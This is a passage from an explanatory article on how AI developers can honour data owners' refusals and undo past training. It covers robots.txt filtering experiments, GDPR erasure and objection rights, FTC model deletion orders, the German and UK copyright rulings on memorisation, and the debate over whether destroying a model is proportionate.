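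Images were harder to filter. Some datasets record only the server that hosts a picture, not the page where it appeared, and Xu and colleagues state that they could not apply site-level refusals to these. One collection did keep page addresses. Admitting only the sites whose robots.txt files they had on record would have discarded about 96% of it. They instead removed only the sites known to have refused, which discarded about 2%.

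### What leaving out the refusers costs

Few companies would copy Apertus if honouring refusals made models much worse. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on small models with 1.5 billion weights. They trained one on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, and another on the same collection without the sites whose robots.txt disallowed AI crawlers in January 2025, which removed 8% of the tokens.

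On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained without the sites that had refused averaged 42.8 and the model trained with them averaged 42.5, effectively a tie. On individual tests, the filtered model scored between 1.4 points lower and 5.3 points higher. Fan and colleagues then removed another 1,158 news sites, whether or not they had refused, and the average was 42.6.

The filtered model was worse at answering questions about tables and lists and at spotting deliberately falsified claims. The gap was clearest in medicine, because large medical publishers are among those that refused. When the researchers restored those publishers' pages for the last stage of a longer training run, the score rose from 61.4 to 63.0 on biomedical research questions and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a set of health and science claims. In a shorter run, the same pages changed both scores by less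 than a point, so even this effect is uncertain.

The result is encouraging but limited. The filtered collection still held about 4.5 trillion tokens, and the models in the main comparison trained on 100 billion each, so neither came close to running out of text. The experiment shows that the remaining pages were as good a mixture as the full set, but it didn't test what happens to a developer that needs every page it can get. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might lose more, and that the gap could widen as more sites refuse.

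The finding weakens the argument that developers can't respect refusals without making their models worse, but it also weakens publishers' position when they sell licences. If a model does equally well without more than a thousand news sites, a developer has little reason to pay any one of them much for training, though it may still need their fresh articles for grounding.

### Replacing the model

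The most practical way to undo past use is to leave the source out of the next model, since companies train new ones often. Before each training run, the developer checks for refusals and leaves out the pages they cover, then releases the new model and retires the old one. The owner has to wait, perhaps a year or more, but the developer pays almost nothing extra because it was going to train the new model anyway.

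Whether the replacement model excludes a source depends on how the developer builds it. Suppose the developer trained a model on the soup recipe in 2024, the blogger refused in 2025, and the developer honours every refusal when it gathers data in 2026.

| How the developer builds the 2026 model | Does the recipe still influence it? |
|---|---|
| From scratch, on the filtered data | No, unless the data includes copies from other sites |
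| By training the 2024 model further on the filtered data | Yes, through the old weights |
| From scratch, on the filtered data and text that the 2024 model wrote | Possibly, through that text |

The Apertus team took the approach in the second row, which is understandable because starting again would have meant repeating 15 trillion tokens of training.

Retiring a model is also up to the developer, unless a regulator or court issues a model deletion order. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can switch it off, although customers who have built products on it may object. A developer that has published its weights can't recall them. The Apertus models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable, so anyone who downloaded the first version can keep using, adapting and sharing it. Xu and colleagues record who downloads the new version and can send those people updates.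 An open developer can do little more than tell people that a better-filtered model exists, and the notice won't reach those who got the weights from someone else.

Text written by models is harder to trace than web pages. Developers increasingly train on it, and 0.7% of the text in the early stages of training Apertus 1.5 came from a synthetic dataset. A filter based on web addresses can remove a blogger's site, but if an older model trained on that site and then wrote a soup recipe, the recipe has no address that leads back to the blogger. The blogger's influence is probably very faint at that point, though it might be stronger for a distinctive writer whose style an older model imitated thousands of times.

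Copies on other sites are the most common problem, even before counting those in datasets derived from old crawls. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared at least 50 consecutive words or word pieces with articles from The New York Times. They found matches in 0.354% of the unfiltered collection and 0.267% of the filtered one, so about three-quarters of the matches remained after filtering removed the newspaper's own site. Some only quoted the newspaper, but others were whole articles that people had reposted. One of these, about a Google and NASA laboratory, was on a personal site that didn't block crawlers.

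## What the law can require after training

Developers can retrain a model without a source or filter the source out of the model's output, but few will do either just because the source's owner asks, unless the law requires it. People have tried to use data protection, consumer protection and copyright law against models that are already trained. In Europe, the outcome often depends on whether the model still contains its training material.

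### Withdrawing consent under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. It protects the blogger's introductory remark that their mother cooks without sugar because of her diabetes, but not the soup recipe itself. The mother can invoke the GDPR herself, although she did not write the page and can't edit its robots.txt file.

Article 7(3) of the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, but withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. Suppose a health app trains a model on a user's records in March with her consent, and she withdraws it in June. The March training remains lawful, but the app can no longer rely on her consent for anything it does with the records after she withdraws it.

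Under the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR, a person who withdraws consent can require a company to erase their data unless it has another legal ground for keeping the data. The right also applies if the company processed the data unlawfully. The company normally has a month to respond, and it must notify everyone to whom it disclosed the data unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Common Crawl has no such duty to publishers who ask it to remove articles.

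AI developers rarely ask for consent before scraping a page, so there is usually none to withdraw. Most rely instead on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires weighing the company's interests against the person's. The mother would have to object under Article 21, and the developer could refuse if it had compelling reasons that overrode her interests. If it accepted her objection, it would have to erase the remark from its stored data. Whether it would also have to change the model depends on whether the model contains personal data.

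### When a model contains personal data

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data, because their weights record only relationships between fragments of words. On that view, people could demand changes to the training files and the chatbot's answers, but not to the model itself.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different view that December in Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024). The Irish regulator had asked when a model counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, and what follows if a developer trained it unlawfully. The Board answered that models trained with personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous" (Varytimidou, *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*), so regulators have to examine each model.

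A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could use it to identify people in its training data or extract their data by prompting it. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* explains that regulators consider whether someone could single a person out, link records about them or infer facts about them. If a chatbot mentions the mother's diabetes when someone enters her name, its model probably contains her personal data. If no realistic prompt produces the remark, the model may be anonymous as far as she is concerned, even though the developer trained it on the same page.

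The mother couldn't run such tests thoroughly, but the developer has to document why it considers the model anonymous. A regulator can treat inadequate documentation as a breach in itself.

### What follows from unlawful training

The EDPB describes three situations:

| Situation | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The developer trained unlawfully and keeps using a model that contains personal data | Regulators decide case by case whether the later use is also unlawful |
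| Another company deploys that model | It must make an appropriate check of whether the training was lawful |
| The developer makes the model anonymous before deploying it | The GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the unlawful training does not affect it |

Under the last row, a developer can keep much of what it gained from unlawful training, provided it can remove the personal data from the model. A regulator could still fine the developer for the training.

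Regulators can also order a developer to erase the part of a dataset that it processed unlawfully. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, but they have to consider whether the order is proportionate and whether retraining would solve the problem. National authorities must take "utmost account" of the opinion, according to the Board secretariat's webinar slides (EDPB, 2025).

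No European regulator appears to have ordered the destruction of a large language model. Deletion orders are also hard to enforce against a company with no European office. France's regulator, the CNIL, ordered the US face-recognition company Clearview AI to delete French residents' data and fined it €20 million in 2022. In 2023 it demanded another €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it had complied.

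### Retraining or filtering

The CNIL published practical guidance on people's rights over AI models in February 2025. If a model contains personal data, the developer should retrain it when someone validly asks for erasure, unless retraining would be disproportionate. The developer can handle requests in groups through periodic retraining. If retraining would be disproportionate, the developer can filter the model's output instead, as long as the filter works well. The CNIL prefers filters that block personal details in general to filters based on a list of people who have complained, because such a list would itself be a collection of personal data.

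Germany's regulators had been stricter in their joint guidance of May 2024. They accepted filters as a useful protection but said that filtering generally isn't erasure under Article 17, because the data may still be in the model. The German position is closer to the ordinary meaning of "erase", but the French one is more realistic about what a developer will do for one person. It also gives the mother most of what she probably wants, since the chatbot would no longer tell strangers about her diabetes.

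### Objecting to Meta's training

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI on the public posts and comments of adult users in the EU, starting on 27 May. It relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis and offered a form for objecting. The plan excluded private messages.

Meta applied each objection only to training that took place after it. A user who objected on 20 May could keep old posts out of the training altogether, but one who objected in July could keep them out only of later training. An objection also did not remove a friend's post that mentioned the user from the training data.

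A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta's AI training before it began, warning that it would be hard to get the data back afterwards. The court refused on 23 May. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, and it gave weight to the posts already being public and to users' ability to object or make them private. Hamburg's authority then dropped its own urgent procedure.

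The court had to decide quickly, so its ruling carries less authority than a judgment after a full trial would. But the dispute shows how much timing matters under data protection law. Anyone who missed the deadline, six weeks after the announcement, had to rely on the much harder argument that Meta must change a finished model.

### The FTC's model deletion orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further with smaller companies, using model deletion orders to require them to destroy what they built with wrongly obtained data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, which had already collapsed, to delete any algorithms derived from the data it had harvested from Facebook users.

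Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever, was the first clear test. It told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photographs unless they turned the feature on, but for most users the feature was on by default, and they couldn't turn it off until April 2019. The company also kept the photographs of people who had deactivated their accounts, after promising to delete them. It combined users' photographs with public datasets to develop face-recognition technology, which it sold to businesses.

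Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete:

- the photographs and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts
- the face data it had derived from users' pictures without their express consent
- any models or algorithms it had developed, even partly, with those users' face data

The company had 90 days to destroy the models and then had to confirm this to the FTC in a sworn statement. The FTC could demand records and interview employees, and it could seek fines if the company broke the order. The FTC did not send engineers to inspect the servers, so a dishonest company might have kept a copy of the weights.

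Destroying the models probably did Everalbum little harm. By then the company had become Paravision, a face-recognition business, and it said that its latest model, released in September 2020, did not use Ever users' data. It had already replaced the old models, as a large developer might if an owner refused permission.

In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about Kurbo, a weight-loss app that it marketed to children as young as eight. The government accused the company of collecting children's data without properly notifying their parents and getting their consent. WW paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and destroy any models or algorithms developed with it. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission imposed similar duties on Ring, which makes doorbell cameras, and Edmodo, an education platform. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition on its shoppers,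 also had to tell other companies to delete the pictures it had shared and anything they had built with those pictures.

All these companies dealt directly with the people whose data they misused, or collected the data in their own shops. Because they knew where the data came from and their models did a narrow job, they could discard the models and build new ones if they wished. The FTC was much more cautious with Amazon, whose Alexa assistant serves millions of people. In 2023 it accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings after parents had asked it to delete them. The resulting order barred Amazon from using such recordings to create or improve its products, but did not require it to destroy Alexa's existing models.

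The recipe blogger would struggle to use this route. The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive practices and enforces certain privacy statutes, and a company whose crawler copies a public page has usually promised the blogger nothing. If a company publicly promises to honour the shared training token and then trains on pages whose owners used it to refuse, the FTC could argue that the promise was deceptive. The blogger would still need the FTC to take the case, since individuals can't sue under the main statute it enforces.

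### The Munich rulings on memorised songs

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT could reproduce from simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that memorising the lyrics in the model was itself an act of reproduction, even though a model stores them as probability values. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the exception for text and data mining covered the copies OpenAI made to assemble its training data, but not the lyrics fixed in the model. According to Hogan Lovells, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

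On 31 July 2026, the same chamber extended this reasoning to music in GEMA's case against Suno, a US company whose model generates songs. According to Conventus Law, GEMA's prompts contained a song's lyrics, title and style, but nothing about its melody, harmony or rhythm. The same lyrics could fit entirely different music, yet Suno's outputs reproduced the original melodies of six songs, so the court concluded that the music must have come from the model.

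Suno argued that its weights couldn't hold even 1% of its training data. The court replied that GEMA claimed only that the model had stored these six songs. The court compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards much of a recording but still counts as a copy.

The comparison with an MP3 is imperfect because an MP3 plays the same song every time, whereas GEMA had to enter identical prompts between 4 and 176 times to get its matches. The court held that a copy need not play back reliably. IPKat's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* disagrees and proposes that a copy exists only where people can perceive the work through normal use of the medium. The evidence that the melodies were in Suno's weights is convincing, but it is harder to say whether copyright law should count that as a copy.

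Under the Munich rulings, the mining exception doesn't cover memorised works, so even a songwriter who never opted out can object to a model that has memorised a song. The rulings don't help the recipe blogger if the model learned only general facts about soup from the page. In *Suno* the chamber added that if developers currently can't prevent memorisation, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all. That would turn the EU's opt-out rule into something close to opt-in, and it fits poorly with Advocate General Szpunar's advice that the exception generally permits training.

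OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, and Suno can appeal to the same court. The EU's Court of Justice may not soon settle whether a trained model is a reproduction, because Szpunar discusses that question only in the part of his opinion about training, an issue he advised the judges not to decide.

### Getty and the meaning of a copy

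Getty Images dropped its main claim against Stability AI, which was over the training of Stable Diffusion, and then relied partly on a UK rule about imports. Under that rule, a company can infringe copyright by importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" if it knows or has reason to believe that the copy is infringing. An article made abroad can count as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

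Getty argued that making Stable Diffusion's weights in the UK would have been an infringement (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*), so downloaded weights can qualify. But she held that the weights were not an infringing copy because they had never stored Getty's pictures.

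In Munich, GEMA produced outputs that closely matched particular songs, whereas the High Court proceeded on the basis that Stable Diffusion contained no copies of Getty's photographs. A claimant who proved memorisation might therefore do better in London. Even so, the English judge considered what the weights contain, while the Munich judges also considered what users could get out of them.

Getty argues on appeal that something can be an "infringing copy" without containing a copy of the work. Tobitt (2025) reports that the judge gave permission to appeal because the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026. It does not appear to have ruled yet.

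### Whether using a model is still copying

Suppose a developer trained a model in the United States in 2024 on a photographer's picture. The photographer refused permission in 2025, and the developer put the model on a new server in Europe in 2026.

| View of the model | Does putting it on the new server infringe? | What the photographer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Regional Court | Yes, if the model memorised the picture | Simple prompts bring the picture out |
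| English High Court in *Getty* | No, if the weights store no copy | A copy in the weights |
| Getty's argument on appeal | Possibly, if the developer imported or dealt in the model knowing the problem | Training the model in the UK would have infringed |

If the model contains a copy, each new installation makes another, so the photographer can object to the 2026 server even if the 2024 training was lawful where it took place. If the model contains no copy, any copying ended when the developer finished training and deleted its files. The photographer might win damages for that copying but would have no continuing act to stop. Getty's argument would go beyond the Munich rulings because it depends on how the developer made the model, whether or not the model memorised anything.

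IE-Forum's *An end to the input/output dichotomy in AI copyright* warns that if courts treat statistical patterns in weights as copies, they could treat any later use of a model as an extension of its training. That is a fair objection to a broad reading of the Munich ruling, but the court tied its finding to particular songs that the model could reproduce.

Compliance is difficult even under the narrower reading. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that developers might combine output filters with licences or retraining for future versions. A filter can stop ChatGPT from printing lyrics, but the memorised lyrics would stay on the server, and the court prohibited that storage. Strict compliance would require OpenAI to remove the lyrics from the model, license them or host the model outside Germany.

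Filters may matter more when a chatbot retrieves an article to answer a question. The Court of Justice of the EU reports Szpunar's view that a provider is responsible for infringing answers if such answers are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them.

### What Anthropic had to destroy

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That was about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two of those libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from them. It had to destroy them within 30 days after the final judgment, unless it had to preserve them for other legal proceedings, and confirm the destruction in writing.

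The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not to destroy or retrain any model. After Judge Alsup's ruling, Anthropic was likely to lose the part of the case about those files. Anthropic said that it had not used the pirated works in any AI system it had released to the public. It could keep the digital copies it had made by buying and scanning printed books, because the judge had found that scanning them was fair use.

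The authors gave up only their claims over past copying. They did not license future training or release claims about what Claude might reproduce. The settlement therefore dealt with the stored copies and paid for past use without undoing it.

### Suits that ask courts to destroy models

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its work. Ziff Davis later made a similar request. The cases were still pending in autumn 2026.

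US copyright law lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies as part of a final judgment. The court can also order the destruction of "articles by means of which such copies may be reproduced", such as printing plates and film negatives. A newspaper could argue that this covers a model that recites its stories, even if the weights aren't themselves a copy. But the court doesn't have to order destruction, so a judge who finds infringement can award damages and leave the model intact. If training on the stories was fair use, the newspaper would have to show that the model's outputs infringe.

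German law also allows for destruction but excludes it where it would be disproportionate.

### Is destroying a model proportionate?

The case against destroying a model is that the effects extend far beyond the claimant's work. Suno trained on millions of recordings, and GEMA sued it over six songs. Destroying the model would discard what it learned from everything else and disrupt customers who did nothing wrong. It would also give the owners of a few works enormous leverage, because a developer might pay far more than the works are worth to save a model that cost millions of dollars to train. Damages, filters and a promise to leave the works out of the next model would do much less harm.

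The argument that one owner's tiny share of the training data doesn't justify destroying a model is strongest when the rest of the data is lawful. Suno got its recordings by circumventing YouTube's protection against downloading, so most of the other owners may have similar complaints. A developer shouldn't get to keep its model because it copied so many people's work that each owner's share is tiny.

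Supporters of destruction reply that without it, a refusal has no force against a company that trains quickly enough. The developer keeps the model and pays damages if the owner can afford to sue, so infringement becomes a cost of doing business. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed the Everalbum order because it made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception". The threat of destruction also gives developers a reason to check for refusals before training and to design models with removable parts, as FlexOlmo's developers did.

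Their reply is persuasive where the developer ignored a refusal already in force or lied to get the data, but much weaker where the developer trained lawfully and the owner objected later. Destroying the model would then penalise conduct that was lawful at the time, which Article 7(3) of the GDPR avoids.

A court could also order the developer to filter the work from the model's answers immediately, leave it out of the next model and retire the old one by a deadline, say within a year. Everalbum had 90 days, but a large language model takes longer to replace. The order could be proportionate for a company like Google, which could retire a model on a fixed date at fairly little cost, but it could ruin a start-up like Alexi if it couldn't afford another training run.
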